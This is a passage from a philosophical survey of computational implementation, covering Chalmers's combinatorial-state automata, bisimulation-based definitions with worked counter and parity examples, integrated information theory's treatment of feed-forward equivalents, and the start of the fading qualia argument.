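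Sprevak also argues that requiring separate regions does not rule out trivial implementations. Any ordinary object contains neighbouring regions that are each open physical systems, so by Putnam's argument each region implements any FSA. If nothing restricts what counts as an input or output, events at the borders can count as signals between the regions. With the right labels, the object as a whole then goes through the states of any chosen CSA.

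This argument has the same weaknesses as Putnam's. The labels must also give the right results for transitions that never occurred. Sprevak says it is not hard to modify the construction to achieve this, but he does not show how. Changing one region while leaving its neighbours alone would probably show that the supposed signals do nothing, just as moving one of Brown's clocks does. Sprevak makes a stronger point when he asks what independence means. He prefers to define it by what the physical features represent, but Chalmers wanted to keep representation out of the definition.

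### What the list of components leaves out

Chalmers intends his definition to cover every kind of computation. To apply it to a Turing machine, for example, we write the machine's overall state as a list. One entry gives the state of the head, which reads and writes the symbols. Each of the other entries describes one square of the tape, giving the symbol on it and whether the head is there. Chalmers says a system implements the Turing machine if it implements the resulting CSA.

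Sprevak objects that the translation loses much of what makes the machine a Turing machine. Engineers distinguish the head, which controls the process, from the data on the tape, and they can build a machine with fewer head states by storing more instructions on its tape. In the CSA, the head and the tape are just entries in the same list. A Turing machine at square 1 also has to pass over every square in between to read square 15,000, whereas any component of a CSA may depend directly on any other.

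Brown makes the related complaint that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step, because its rules can list the right result for every starting state. Brown adds that, without restrictions, CSAs could "compute" functions that no computer can compute. Chalmers accepts that infinite lists need restrictions, so that nobody can hide an infinite amount of information in the components or their rules. Those restrictions would not rule out the single-step machine, because it has a finite version for any finite range of inputs.

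One could mark some components as data and others as control, and add conditions on how each kind must be built. Sprevak thinks this would work for Turing machines but would make the definition worse for machines that divide their work differently, such as quantum computers and ACT-R, a model of human thought that distinguishes knowledge of facts from knowledge of procedures. He likens Chalmers's approach to being asked how to implement one computer and describing a different one that gives the same outputs.

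The criticism matters if the goal is to explain how a particular system works, because two machines that use memory differently may need different explanations even if both fit the same CSA. The criticism is less of a problem for Chalmers's argument about minds, which requires only that implementing some CSA be enough for a mind. Sprevak grants that a system that fits one of these other descriptions almost certainly fits a CSA description too.

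### One system with many causal structures

Scheutz questions the idea of mirroring itself, because physical structure is finer than formal structure. Two low voltages in the engineer's L circuit, such as 0.2 and 0.7 volts, may lead to slightly different voltages later. If the circuit's causal structure includes all these differences, it can't be the same as the structure of a four-state machine.

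Chalmers answers that a physical system has many causal structures, one for each way of grouping its states. At the finest level, the circuit's structure is far richer than the counter's. Grouping its exact states into high and low voltages gives another structure, which matches the counter's table one to one. The circuit implements the counter because of that match, even though it also has the finer structure.

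The reply answers the objection, but it means that two implementations of the same computation need less in common. They must share a causal structure at one level of grouping but may differ at every finer level. The choice of groupings also matters more, because Putnam's labels are groupings too, and only the strong conditionals and naturalness exclude them. Scheutz prefers to define implementation through bisimulation, which does not require a one-to-one match even after grouping.

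On Chalmers's account, an engineer has to intervene on a board's parts to find out whether it implements the two-bit counter. The engineer would set H and L to each of the four combinations, send in a 0 and then a 1 from each, and check both circuits and the output. That makes eight kinds of trial, and the engineer should repeat each one at different exact voltages. Watching the board count correctly is much weaker evidence, because two clocks or a strip of paper could do the same.

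### Components with functions and definite states

Other philosophers think matching a formal table is not enough. Miłkowski (2011) largely agrees with Chalmers's structural analysis, but objects that it pays too little attention to what systems implement. Miłkowski and Gualtiero Piccinini each defend a mechanistic account, on which a computing system is an organised set of components that do something together. In Piccinini's version, the system must also have the function of manipulating states according to a rule that depends only on the differences between the states, not on what they are made of.

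Appealing to functions lets a mechanist say that a computer has broken. If the H circuit gets stuck at 1, the board no longer satisfies the counter's conditionals, so on Chalmers's definition it has stopped implementing the counter. A mechanist can add that the circuit is still supposed to carry and is failing to. But a mechanist must then explain what gives the circuit its function. If a board with identical circuits came together by accident and nobody ever used it, it would pass all the engineer's trials, but it would not be a computer on a view that ties functions to design or use.

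A mechanist therefore wants evidence beyond the trials. An investigator would open the device, identify its components, and find out what each contributes to the whole. For an artefact, design documents would help establish what the components are for. For a brain, the investigator might ask how a circuit helps the animal, or why it evolved.

Neal Anderson and Piccinini returned to mappings in *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024). Their robust mapping account places the restrictions on the physical states, which must be physically definite and carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the formal states they stand for.

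This requirement excludes Putnam's rock because the rock carries information that the automaton does not. No exact state of the rock ever recurs, so each one determines the minute, whereas state A of the formal machine is compatible with the first, third, fifth or seventh. This reason has little to do with counterfactuals. The strip of paper fails in the same way, because a strip with five 1s differs from a strip with one, although the counter is in C1 in both cases. The growing memories fail even more clearly, because they never erase anything. Anderson and Piccinini can therefore exclude them without asking how natural it is to group the states.

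In practice, physical and formal information could hardly match perfectly. A real circuit warms up as it runs, so a precise enough thermometer might show roughly how many steps the circuit has taken. To say that the circuit implements a counter, we have to ignore some of these traces or describe the states in a way that excludes them. The account therefore needs a principle for deciding which traces can be left out. We would test for implementation by measuring the physical states and comparing the information they carry about earlier and later steps with the information the formal states carry.

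### Computations that need meaning

Michael Rescorla thinks some computations require more than the right pattern of causes inside the machine. In *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013), he supports this by arguing that instructions in programming languages are sometimes about numbers, not just marks.

Consider a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given the numerals 12 and 42, a machine prints 6, which is correct. Now suppose a community that writes its numbers in base 13 uses a physically identical machine. In base 13, 12 stands for fifteen and 42 for fifty-four, so the greatest common divisor is three, but the machine still prints 6. The two machines have the same causal structure, but only the first finds greatest common divisors. If the program's instructions concern numbers, then only the first machine implements it, because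 of how the people around the machines use numerals.

Rescorla (2014), in *A theory of computational implementation*, gives a general account that covers both kinds of case. A system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it, meaning that the system reliably moves between computational states as the model's instructions require. For the two-bit counter, this comes close to Chalmers's definition, because the table specifies only marks and changes between them. If a model's instructions refer to numbers, the system must also have states that represent those numbers.

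*Computational Implementation* (2016) also presents this theory, and departs from most others by not looking for non-circular conditions on implementation. A critic may object that this explains too little, since "the model accurately describes the system" is close to what philosophers wanted a theory of implementation to clarify. However, the theory avoids Sprevak's complaint about CSAs, which was that they force every computation into a single format.

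Chalmers can accept the example of the numerals and still keep meaning out of his definition. He can say that both machines implement the same procedure for manipulating marks, and that the community's conventions determine what the marks stand for. This separates implementation from interpretation, and it fits the claim that brains have minds because of their causal organisation. Rescorla can answer that this reply changes the subject, because the programmer's instructions were about numbers. The disagreement is partly about what to call "computation", but it also affects what an investigator has to examine. Measurements inside the machine cannot show that the numeral 12 stands for twelve, so to establish that, the investigator must look at how people use the machine, or at whatever else gives its states their meaning.

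If some computations depend on meaning, a theory of mind that relies on them has to explain where the meaning comes from. Sprevak points out that cognitive science hopes to explain mental life without presupposing it. Users can give a calculator's numerals their meaning, but nobody reads a brain's states that way, so any meaning those states have must come from something else, such as the brain's causal connections with the things around it.

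## Implementation as bisimulation

Most theories of implementation pair the physical states of a device with the states of a formal machine. In 1998, Scheutz rejected all theories of this kind, including Chalmers's. He agreed with Putnam that a clever choice of physical states always yields a suitable pairing, and he thought that Chalmers's reply did not address the core of Putnam's construction. He also wanted to keep counterfactuals out of the theory, because philosophers disagree about their nature and legitimacy.

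A year later, Scheutz (1999), in *When Physical Systems Realize Functions*, replaced computation and implementation with a single concept, the realization of a function. He developed it from physical theories and added practical constraints, which led him to define a "digital system" that covers only physical systems people could use and perhaps build. The engineer's parity circuit shows why someone might want to start from a physical theory. Circuit theory already describes the device in terms of voltages and how they change, so nobody has to invent states for it. They would have to for a rock, because no theory of rocks groups together its conditions at 12:00, 12:02 and 12:04.

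In 2001, Scheutz proposed a new definition of implementation based on bisimulation, which Robin Milner, David Park and other computer scientists had developed around 1980 to decide when two interacting programs behave alike. He argued that an isomorphism, or one-to-one matching, between physical and computational states is the wrong basis for the definition. He thought bisimulation would exclude unwanted implementations and fit better with computational practice.

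### Matching every step

Let M and N be two machines with the same inputs and outputs, and let R be a set of pairs (s, t), where s is a state of M and t is a state of N. R is a bisimulation if every pair (s, t) in it meets two conditions for every input i:

- If M can go from s to s′ on input i with output o, then N can go from t to some t′ on the same input with the same output, and (s′, t′) is also in R.
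- If N can go from t to t′ on input i with output o, then M can go from s to some s′ on the same input with the same output, and (s′, t′) is also in R.

The machines are bisimilar if some bisimulation contains the pair of their starting states.

Bisimulation can be described as a game between two players. The first player chooses either machine and makes a step in it, and the second player must make a step in the other machine with the same input and output. The first player may switch machines before each new step. The machines are bisimilar if the second player can always reply, however long the game lasts.

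The four-state counter and the parity machine are bisimilar by the relation

R = {(C0, Even), (C1, Odd), (C2, Even), (C3, Odd)}.

To prove this, we check what happens to each pair on each input.

| Pair | On input 0 | On input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (C0, Even) | both output 0, next pair (C0, Even) | both output 1, next pair (C1, Odd) |
| (C1, Odd) | both output 1, next pair (C1, Odd) | both output 0, next pair (C2, Even) |
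| (C2, Even) | both output 0, next pair (C2, Even) | both output 1, next pair (C3, Odd) |
| (C3, Odd) | both output 1, next pair (C3, Odd) | both output 0, next pair (C0, Even) |

The outputs agree in all eight cases, and the next pair is always in R. Each machine has only one possible step for each state and input, so these checks establish both conditions. R also contains the starting pair (C0, Even), which completes the proof.

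The two machines are not isomorphic, because the counter has four states and the parity machine has two, so their states can't be matched one to one. A homomorphism (a many-to-one mapping that preserves transitions) from the counter to the parity machine takes C0 and C2 to Even, and C1 and C3 to Odd. There is none in the other direction, because Even would have to map to both C0 and C2.

Two machines can be bisimilar without a homomorphism in either direction. Suppose a third machine counts 1s modulo 6 and also outputs the lowest binary digit of its count. A homomorphism from this machine to the four-state counter would have to match each step of one with a step of the other. But six 1s return the six-state machine to its starting state and leave the four-state counter two states past its own, so no such homomorphism exists. The reverse mapping fails for a similar reason. We still get a bisimulation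 if we pair each state in one machine with every state in the other whose count has the same parity.

This flexibility is useful for physical devices, where different low voltages lead to slightly different voltages later. A relation can still pair every low voltage with Even, as long as the circuit responds correctly from each one and the later voltages are also paired with appropriate states.

Bisimulation still involves counterfactuals. Its conditions cover every step a system can make, including steps it never makes, and the definition doesn't explain what makes it true that the system would make them.

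### A counter with two states

Reversing every pair in R gives another bisimulation, because the two conditions change places. Suppose that a device implements a machine whenever the two are bisimilar and only inputs and outputs have to match. Then the counter circuit implements the parity machine, which seems right. But the two-state parity circuit also implements the four-state counter, and no longer needs a strip of paper. A low voltage stands for both C0 and C2, and a high voltage for both C1 and C3.

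By the same reasoning, the parity circuit implements a counter modulo 6, a counter modulo a million, and a counter that never resets, even though nothing in the circuit distinguishes an input with two 1s from one with four.

On Chalmers's definition, the two-state circuit does not implement the counter. His mapping gives each physical state exactly one formal state, and every formal state must have at least one physical state. If low voltages stand for C0, no physical state is left for C2. The engineer could assign voltages below half a volt to C0 and the rest of the low range to C2, but the circuit would then have to move between those two ranges as the counter's table requires, which an ordinary two-voltage circuit does not do.

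The two-state circuit counts as implementing the counter because one physical state is allowed to stand for several formal states, and a one-way condition that allows this can have the same result as bisimulation. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) says that a system implements a computation when their states correspond so that, whenever the computation would move to a new state, the physical states change accordingly. If this correspondence may pair one physical state with two formal ones, the circuit meets the condition. When the counter goes from C1 to C2, for example, the circuit goes from a high voltage to a low one, and low voltages correspond to C2. The symmetry of bisimulation makes no difference here because, in a machine with exactly one step for each state and input, matching in one direction guarantees matching in the other.

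Scheutz concludes that his definition of implementation cannot distinguish bisimilar systems that are isomorphic from bisimilar systems that are not. The counter and the parity machine are not isomorphic, and they are bisimilar only while the counter's high digit is hidden. Whether Scheutz has to accept that a two-state device implements a four-state counter therefore depends on whether his definition makes that digit observable.

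### The same outputs on every input

The counter and the parity machine illustrate a general theorem. Suppose two machines are deterministic, so each state and input allows only one step, and both accept every input in every state. If only their outputs are observable, they are bisimilar exactly when they give the same outputs on every sequence of inputs.

One half of the proof is easy. If a bisimulation pairs the starting states, then the two machines give the same output on the first input and move to states that the bisimulation also pairs. The same is then true for each later input in the sequence.

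To prove the other half, suppose the machines M and N give the same outputs on every input sequence. Let R be the set of pairs (s, t) such that M started in s and N started in t give the same outputs on every input sequence. We need to show that R is a bisimulation.

Take any pair (s, t) in R and any input i. The machines give the same output on i, because i is an input sequence of length one. Let s′ and t′ be the states they move to, and let w be any further sequence of inputs. The machines agree on i followed by w when they start from s and t. Their outputs during w are the same as if they had started from s′ and t′, so they also agree on w from those states. Therefore (s′, t′) is in R. The starting states are in R by assumption, which completes the proof.

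Chalmers's finite-state automata are deterministic and have a rule for every combination of state and input, so the theorem applies to all of them. For these machines, if only outputs are observable, defining implementation as bisimulation requires only that the device give the right outputs.

### When a choice is made

The proof used determinism at the step where t′ is taken to be the only state N could reach from t on input i. Without determinism, two systems can allow the same sequences of events and still not be bisimilar.

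The standard example compares a.(b + c) with a.b + a.c. A dot means "and then", and a plus sign marks a choice. Let *a* be inserting a coin into a drinks machine, *b* pressing the tea button and *c* pressing the coffee button. In a.(b + c), both buttons work after the coin goes in. In a.b + a.c, inserting the coin leads either to a state where only the tea button works or to one where only the coffee button works. Both machines allow the same two complete sequences, coin then tea and coin then coffee.

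Suppose a bisimulation paired the starting states of a.b + a.c and a.(b + c). When a.b + a.c takes a coin and moves to its tea-only state, a.(b + c) must match the step by taking a coin, which leads to the state where both buttons work. The bisimulation must then pair these two states. But the coffee button works in only one of them, so the pair violates the definition.

A customer could discover this difference by trying the coffee button often enough to notice that a.b + a.c sometimes refuses. Other differences are harder to detect. Suppose two machines each have a single button and sometimes serve tea, sometimes coffee. One selects the drink when the coin drops, and the other when the customer presses the button. No number of ordinary purchases would distinguish them, even if the customer recorded every refusal. They are not bisimilar, though, because after the coin drops only one machine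 can still serve either drink. To detect this from outside, someone would have to copy the machine several times just after the coin dropped and press the button on each copy. If the machine had already selected the drink, all the copies would serve the same one.

Nondeterminism also makes the two-way condition stronger than requiring each system to match the other separately. Suppose a reliable machine always lets the customer press the tea button after paying, while a faulty one sometimes takes the coin and stops. The faulty machine can match everything the reliable one does, and the reliable machine can match everything the faulty one does, because a stopped machine makes no further steps to match. But the two are not bisimilar. In the game, the first player makes the faulty machine take the coin and stop, then switches to the reliable machine and presses the tea button, which the second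 player cannot match on the stopped machine.

For nondeterministic systems, then, bisimulation preserves some information about how a system works that a list of its possible runs leaves out, such as when a choice occurs. This could matter for real devices, because a description in terms of high and low voltages is nondeterministic if noise occasionally determines whether a voltage settles high or low. But bisimulation doesn't help distinguish the counter from the parity machine, since both are deterministic.

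### Reducing the counter to two states

A procedure called partition refinement decides which states of a finite system are bisimilar. It starts with groups of states that are too large and splits them until no more splits are needed.

For the counter, we first group states that give the same output on each input. C0 and C2 both output 0 on a 0 and 1 on a 1, while C1 and C3 both output 1 on a 0 and 0 on a 1, so the groups are {C0, C2} and {C1, C3}. Next we check whether states in the same group move to the same group on the same input. On a 0, every state stays where it is. On a 1, C0 and C2 both move into {C1, C3}, and C1 and C3 both move into {C0, C2}. No group needs splitting, so the procedure stops. If we treat each group as a single state, we get the parity machine.

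We compare the two machines directly by running the procedure on all six states together. It produces the groups {C0, C2, Even} and {C1, C3, Odd}. The starting states C0 and Even are in the same group, so the machines are bisimilar.

A counter with different outputs takes longer. Suppose it outputs 1 only when it resets from C3 to C0, and otherwise outputs 0. The procedure then goes through these stages:

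| Stage | Groups | Reason for the next split |
|---|---|---|
| Start | {C0, C1, C2}, {C3} | on a 1, C2 moves to C3, but C0 and C1 do not |
| After one split | {C0, C1}, {C2}, {C3} | on a 1, C1 moves to C2, but C0 does not |
| After two splits | {C0}, {C1}, {C2}, {C3} | none needed |

All four states remain separate, because any two of them respond differently to some sequence of inputs. For example, two more 1s cause a reset from C2 but not from C0. A two-state device could not reproduce this counter's outputs, so it would not count as an implementation even under a definition based only on outputs.

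The procedure always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one group and there cannot be more groups than states. It never separates bisimilar states, because it separates two states only when some sequence of inputs produces different outputs from them. When it stops, the pairs of states that are still in the same group form a bisimulation.

Partition refinement also works for nondeterministic systems, where it compares the sets of groups that each state can reach. It is much faster in the worst case than known methods of checking whether two such systems allow the same sequences of events, because those methods can take exponential time. The number of states can still make partition refinement impractical. Chalmers's example of a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) with 1,000 components has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, too many for any computer to list.

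### The return of behaviourism

If implementation is defined as bisimulation and only outputs are observable, any device with the right outputs implements the right automaton. At least for finite-state automata (FSAs), functionalism then collapses into behaviourism, as Putnam predicted.

In 1996, Chalmers argued for a similar conclusion without mentioning bisimulation. His argument begins with a principle about the computational basis of cognition. Suppose a system implements two automata, F and G, that each suffice to produce its behaviour, and G itself implements F. The system's cognitive properties then come from F, because any structure G adds is irrelevant detail about how the system implements F.

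The argument's other premise, a theorem from a textbook by John Hopcroft and Jeffrey Ullman, is that any two FSAs with the same input-output behaviour implement a common, simpler FSA that also has this behaviour. Partition refinement finds this simpler FSA. By the principle, if two systems always behave alike and their cognitive properties depend on FSAs, those properties depend on the same simpler FSA, so the systems must have the same cognitive properties.

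This argument requires only that the counter circuit implement the parity machine, which Chalmers's own definition supports. It does not require the less plausible claim that the parity circuit implements the counter. He concluded that anyone who wants to keep functionalism distinct from behaviourism must either reject the principle or stop treating FSAs as the basis of cognition.

The principle has some merit. Functionalists already ignore many details, such as whether a brain consists of neurons or transistors, and a chip's timing circuits seem equally irrelevant to what someone thinks. But the principle also excludes any structure that never affects the output, even if it is a large part of what the system does. Partition refinement reduces Chalmers's primality tester that always outputs 0 to a machine with one state, so all its arithmetic would count as irrelevant detail.

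The resulting behaviourism is less crude than it may sound, because minimisation merges two states only if every future sequence of inputs would produce the same outputs from both. A person who thinks of a number and keeps it secret would usually reveal it in some circumstances, for example if someone offered enough money. The smallest machine with that person's behaviour therefore needs different states for different secret numbers.

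But bisimulation still does not depend on how a system arrives at its responses. Chalmers considers a lookup table that stores an output for every series of inputs. An infinite table with the right entries would be bisimilar to whatever automaton described a person. Chalmers finds it troubling that such a table might be as conscious as a human being. A finite table would eventually run out of entries, but he points out that human lives are also finite.

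Requiring only bisimulation would also undo Chalmers's remedy, which was to replace FSAs with CSAs. If only inputs and outputs have to match, a CSA is bisimilar to the FSA we get by treating each list of component values as a single label, so dividing the state into components makes no difference.

Scheutz thought that his definition did not harm computationalism, but that its consequences for functionalism were unclear and needed more work. Treating the two differently makes sense if functionalism is about causal roles inside a system and computationalism is only about which computation the system performs. A computationalist could say that two bisimilar systems perform the same computation by different causal means, but a functionalist who defines mental states by their causal roles cannot disregard those means as easily.

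### Making internal states observable

A definition by bisimulation can take account of internal states if it makes some of them observable. To do this, we label each state and require the bisimulation to pair only states with the same label, in addition to meeting the conditions on steps and outputs.

A requirement of this kind is needed to exclude Putnam's rock. Putnam's automaton alternates between A and B and has no inputs or outputs. If its states also have no observable properties, the relation that pairs every state of the rock with both A and B is a bisimulation, because the rock and the automaton always have a next state. The rock would then implement the automaton even if no one grouped its states by the minute. But if A and B have different labels, something in the rock has to correspond to the difference.

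Suppose we label each of the counter's states with its high digit, so that C0 and C1 are labeled 0, and C2 and C3 are labeled 1. If the two-state circuit were still bisimilar to the counter, its starting state Even would have to pair with C0 and so be labeled 0. After two 1s, the circuit is back in Even, but the counter is in C2, which is labeled 1. Even cannot have both labels, so the circuit no longer implements the counter.

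The earlier theorem still applies if we treat the labels as additional outputs. Two deterministic machines are bisimilar exactly when their outputs and labels agree on every sequence of inputs. The labels, not the move from isomorphism to bisimulation, therefore exclude the two-state circuit. We now have to ask what determines a physical state's label, which is very close to the question Scheutz wanted to avoid when he rejected state-to-state correspondence.

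The parity circuit with a strip of paper shows how easily labels can go wrong. If the strip starts blank and determines the high digit, the combined device has the right labels and outputs for every sequence of inputs, so it is bisimilar to the labelled counter.

We can exclude the strip by requiring the relation to cover every combination of the device's parts, including combinations that never arise in normal use. This amounts to Chalmers's requirement that the parts be recombinable, which the strip does not meet.

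Suppose every formal state has its own label, and the relation must cover all the formal states and all the relevant physical ones. Each of these physical states then has exactly one formal partner, so the relation is a mapping from physical states onto formal states that preserves every transition. This is Chalmers's definition for FSAs. Bisimulation thus allows a range of definitions, from input-output equivalence for deterministic machines, when only outputs are observable, to Chalmers's mapping, when every state is observable. Choosing a definition between these extremes requires a reason to make some internal states observable and leave others hidden.

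### Hidden steps and causal order

Real devices usually take several physical steps to carry out one formal step. When the counter goes from C1 to C2, the L circuit might switch before the H circuit. The board would then briefly show [0, 0] between [0, 1] and [1, 0], a step that is not in the formal table.

Weak bisimulation handles this by treating some steps as silent. One system may match a visible step of the other with the same visible step and any number of silent steps before or after it. It may match a silent step with any number of silent steps, including zero. If the digits are observable, the engineer must also specify that they are read only after both circuits have settled, because otherwise the brief [0, 0] would look like C0.

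Weak bisimulation ignores silent steps, so whether two systems are weakly bisimilar can depend on which steps count as silent. Euclid's two procedures for finding the greatest common divisor are weakly bisimilar if each outputs only its answer and all the working is silent, but not if each also outputs every intermediate number. For 12 and 42, the subtraction procedure would output 30 and 18 before reaching 6, while the division procedure would get the remainder 6 in its first step.

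Weak bisimulation also ignores some possible endless delays. A device that always answers can be weakly bisimilar to one that could repeat a silent loop forever, as long as the second can still leave the loop and answer. But a silent step matters if it removes an option. A drinks machine that may silently disable its tea button is not weakly bisimilar to one whose tea button always works.

History-preserving bisimulation keeps information about causes that ordinary bisimulation leaves out. Two lamps that each switch on once, in either order, might be independent, or a controller might choose which comes on first and switch on the other only because the first has come on. Ordinary bisimulation cannot distinguish these cases, because in both of them either lamp can come on first, and the only remaining step is then for the other to come on.

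A history-preserving bisimulation matches the events in two runs as well as the states. If one event depends on an earlier one, the matching event in the other system must depend on the match of that earlier event, and the matching must still hold as the runs grow longer. The independent lamps do not match the controlled ones, because in the controlled pair the second lamp depends on the first.

The same idea applies to Brown's two synchronised clocks, which reproduce the digits of a counter that receives a 1 at every step. Suppose each change in a digit counts as an event. In the counter, the high digit changes because the low digit has already become 1. In the clocks, each change depends only on earlier changes in the same clock, so no history-preserving bisimulation matches them with the counter.

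This brings the definition closer to Chalmers's idea of shared causal structure, but the dependencies between events have to be given in advance. A recording of the two clocks' digits would look the same as a recording of the counter's. To establish the dependencies, someone would have to hold the low digit at 0 and see whether the high digit still switches.

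## Systems that compute the same but differ causally, and what this means for minds

The parity circuit and the four-state counter give the same reports although they have different parts. Devices can differ much more than this and still agree, especially if they only have to handle a fixed number of inputs. Suppose a device has to compute the parity of exactly four inputs, which arrive all at once on four wires. An XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so one gate can compute the parity of the first two inputs. A second XOR gate combines that result with the third input, and a third gate brings in the fourth. This circuit is feed-forward, meaning that signals pass through it in only one direction. A lookup table could do the same job by storing an answer for each of the 16 possible input patterns.

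### Counting states, parts and loops

A device contains a feedback loop if the later state of some part depends on that part's earlier state, directly or through other parts.

| Device | States | Parts | Feedback loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity circuit | 2 | 1 memory cell, 1 gate | 1 |
| Four-state counter | 4 | 2 memory cells, 3 gates | 2, each from a cell to itself |
| Feed-forward circuit for 4 inputs | 1 | 3 gates | 0 |
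| Lookup table for 4 inputs | 1 | 16 stored answers | 0 |

The last two devices have one state because they retain nothing from one set of inputs to the next. For 20 inputs, the feed-forward circuit would need 19 gates and the table would need 1,048,576 answers, but the parity circuit and the counter would not change.

The computation determines the number of states but not the number of gates, which depends on the device. For example, an engineer can build an XOR gate from four simpler NAND gates without changing the parity table. A combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) describes a system at an intermediate level of detail. It specifies how many components there are and which depend on which, but not how to build them.

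Loops are harder to count, because their number depends on how closely we look. Many memory cells store a digit with two gates that each keep the other in its current state, so a cell that looks like a single part contains a loop. The lookup table has no loops if its answers are fixed in the wiring, but at least 16 if each answer is stored in such a cell.

More computational complexity therefore doesn't mean more causal complexity. The lookup table has the fewest states and the most parts.

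Loops do affect what a device can compute if the inputs never end. In a finite feed-forward circuit, which has no loops, an input stops affecting the output after a fixed number of steps. Parity always depends on the first input, however long ago it arrived, so a feed-forward circuit can replace the parity circuit only for a limited time.

### Integrated information

Such differences in causal structure matter a great deal in integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) explains that IIT starts from the claim that every experience exists for its subject and is specific, unitary, definite and structured. The theory then requires the physical basis of the experience to have matching properties, which it defines in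 terms of the power of a system's parts to affect one another.

To apply the theory, we first need a table of the probabilities that each state of the system will lead to each other state. An experimenter would get this table by setting the parts to every possible combination of states and observing what follows. We then find the cut that divides the system in two while changing its causes and effects the least. The size of that change is the system's degree of integration. Among overlapping sets of parts, the theory counts only the most integrated as a possible seat of consciousness. It measures the amount of consciousness by Φ, which adds up the causes and effects that the parts and groups of parts have within the whole, and the relations among those causes and effects. The calculation grows quickly. One small lattice of units has more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452.

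If influence between the parts runs in only one direction, Φ is zero, because a cut in the other direction changes nothing. The two-digit counter as a whole therefore has zero Φ, since the low digit affects the high digit but not the reverse.

We can build the same counter with influence in both directions by changing which pair of digits stands for each state.

| State | C0 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
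| Ordinary binary digits | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| Reordered digits | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |

Suppose a 1 arrives at every step. In the reordered counter, the first digit takes the second digit's old value, and the second digit takes the opposite of the first digit's old value. Cutting either connection would change what the pair does, so Φ is above zero. An extra XOR gate lets the reordered counter report parity. Both counters go through C0, C1, C2 and C3 in the same order, so a one-to-one matching of their states preserves every transition, yet IIT treats the two counters differently.

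### Isomorphic systems with and without feedback

Hanson and Walker (2019), in *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies*, constructed pairs of this kind from systems that IIT counts as conscious. (A philosophical zombie behaves just like a conscious being but has no experiences.) Their smallest system has two parts and four states. One part becomes 1 if both parts were 1, and the other becomes 1 if either was 1. In its counterpart, the first part keeps its own value, so it receives no feedback from the second.

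| State now | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state in the original (AND, OR) | 00 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| Next state in the counterpart (COPY, OR) | 00 | 01 | 11 | 11 |

Swapping the names 01 and 11 turns either row of transitions into the other. Hanson and Walker report that Φ is above zero in every state of the original and zero in every state of the counterpart. The positive values are uncertain because IIT's formula at the time did not specify how to break certain ties. Depending on how they are broken, a pair of AND and OR gates can have any of 83 values of Φ, including zero.

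Their second example has three parts and eight states. The original uses an XOR gate and two XNOR gates, which output 1 when their inputs are equal. In the counterpart, where Φ is again zero, one part reverses its own value at every step, another keeps its own value, and the third copies the second.

This method works without adding states only if the states can be divided into two equal groups that each move together, and those groups can be halved in the same way, down to single states. For other systems, Hanson and Walker rely on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, according to which any automaton can be broken into a chain of simpler automata that influence one another in only one direction. They infer that every system with positive Φ has an equivalent with a Φ of zero.

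That inference needs a qualification, because the theorem allows the chain to include automata with more than two states. When a one-way chain of two-state parts receives constant 1s, the first part repeats after one or two steps, and each later part can at most double the length of the cycle. The chain can therefore have a cycle of 2, 4 or 8 steps, but it cannot indefinitely match a counter that restarts after every three 1s. For that, the chain needs a three-state part, and if an engineer builds that part from two-state parts, influence has to flow both ways between them.

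Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, applied the method to a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. Its eight states can be encoded in three binary digits. Assigning the digits at random gave a circuit with feedback and positive Φ, while a careful assignment gave one without feedback and with zero Φ. Ordinary binary counting would also avoid feedback, since no digit depends on a higher one. If we infer a system's experiences from its finite-state automaton (FSA), the two tollbooths must have the same experiences, and IIT is false. If we infer them from the CSA instead, IIT could still be true, but Hanson and Walker think no experiment could then prove it wrong. They conclude that a measure of consciousness should not change when only the labels of the states change.

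Calling this a difference in "labels" is misleading, because the digits are states of separate parts, and reassigning them changes which parts affect which. On Chalmers's definition, the two tollbooths implement the same FSA but different CSAs, and an engineer could distinguish them by forcing one digit to change and watching the others. Φ therefore depends on a real physical difference that the FSA leaves out. IIT's critics doubt that consciousness also depends on it, and the example alone does not settle that question.

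### A computer that simulates another system

The same issue arises when one system simulates another. In *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024) analysed pairs of systems made of simple on/off units. One system in each pair was a basic stored-program computer, which keeps its instructions in memory and carries them out in sequence. It simulated the other with complete functional equivalence. By IIT's principles, the two did not have the same experiences, whatever the simulated system did. Findlay and colleagues infer that a digital computer could simulate a person's behaviour, and possibly even the neurons in their brain, without having that person's experiences.

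*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a computer would probably not form one causal entity but many small ones, whatever software it ran. On this theory, an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious if its parts affected one another much as neurons do. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticises the theory's implication that even a flawless simulation of a human brain on an ordinary computer would not be conscious.

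Chalmers would say that the computer does have the simulated system's causal structure when its parts are grouped by the simulated unit they represent, even though every influence passes through the processor. If each unit has its own place in memory, changing the value stored there changes the other stored values later, just as changing the unit would have changed its neighbours.

IIT also allows groupings. According to Marshall and colleagues, a large unit can consist of many small ones and take several small time steps to change. But each large unit must have irreducible causal power, so that unintegrated pieces cannot make up an integrated whole. Chalmers and the supporters of IIT agree that a mind depends on causal structure and that Putnam's groupings are illegitimate, but they disagree about which of the remaining groupings count.

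### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers thinks that functional organisation fully determines experience. On this principle, a conscious person and a robot have exactly alike experiences if they have the same organisation at a fine enough grain, for example if the robot has a chip that does the work of each neuron. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends the principle with two thought experiments about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.

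The fading qualia argument goes as follows.

1. Suppose the robot has the person's organisation but no experiences.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into the robot by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that responds exactly as the neuron did. The organisation would stay the same, and so would everything the person said and did.
3. At some point the experiences would have to vanish, either suddenly or gradually.
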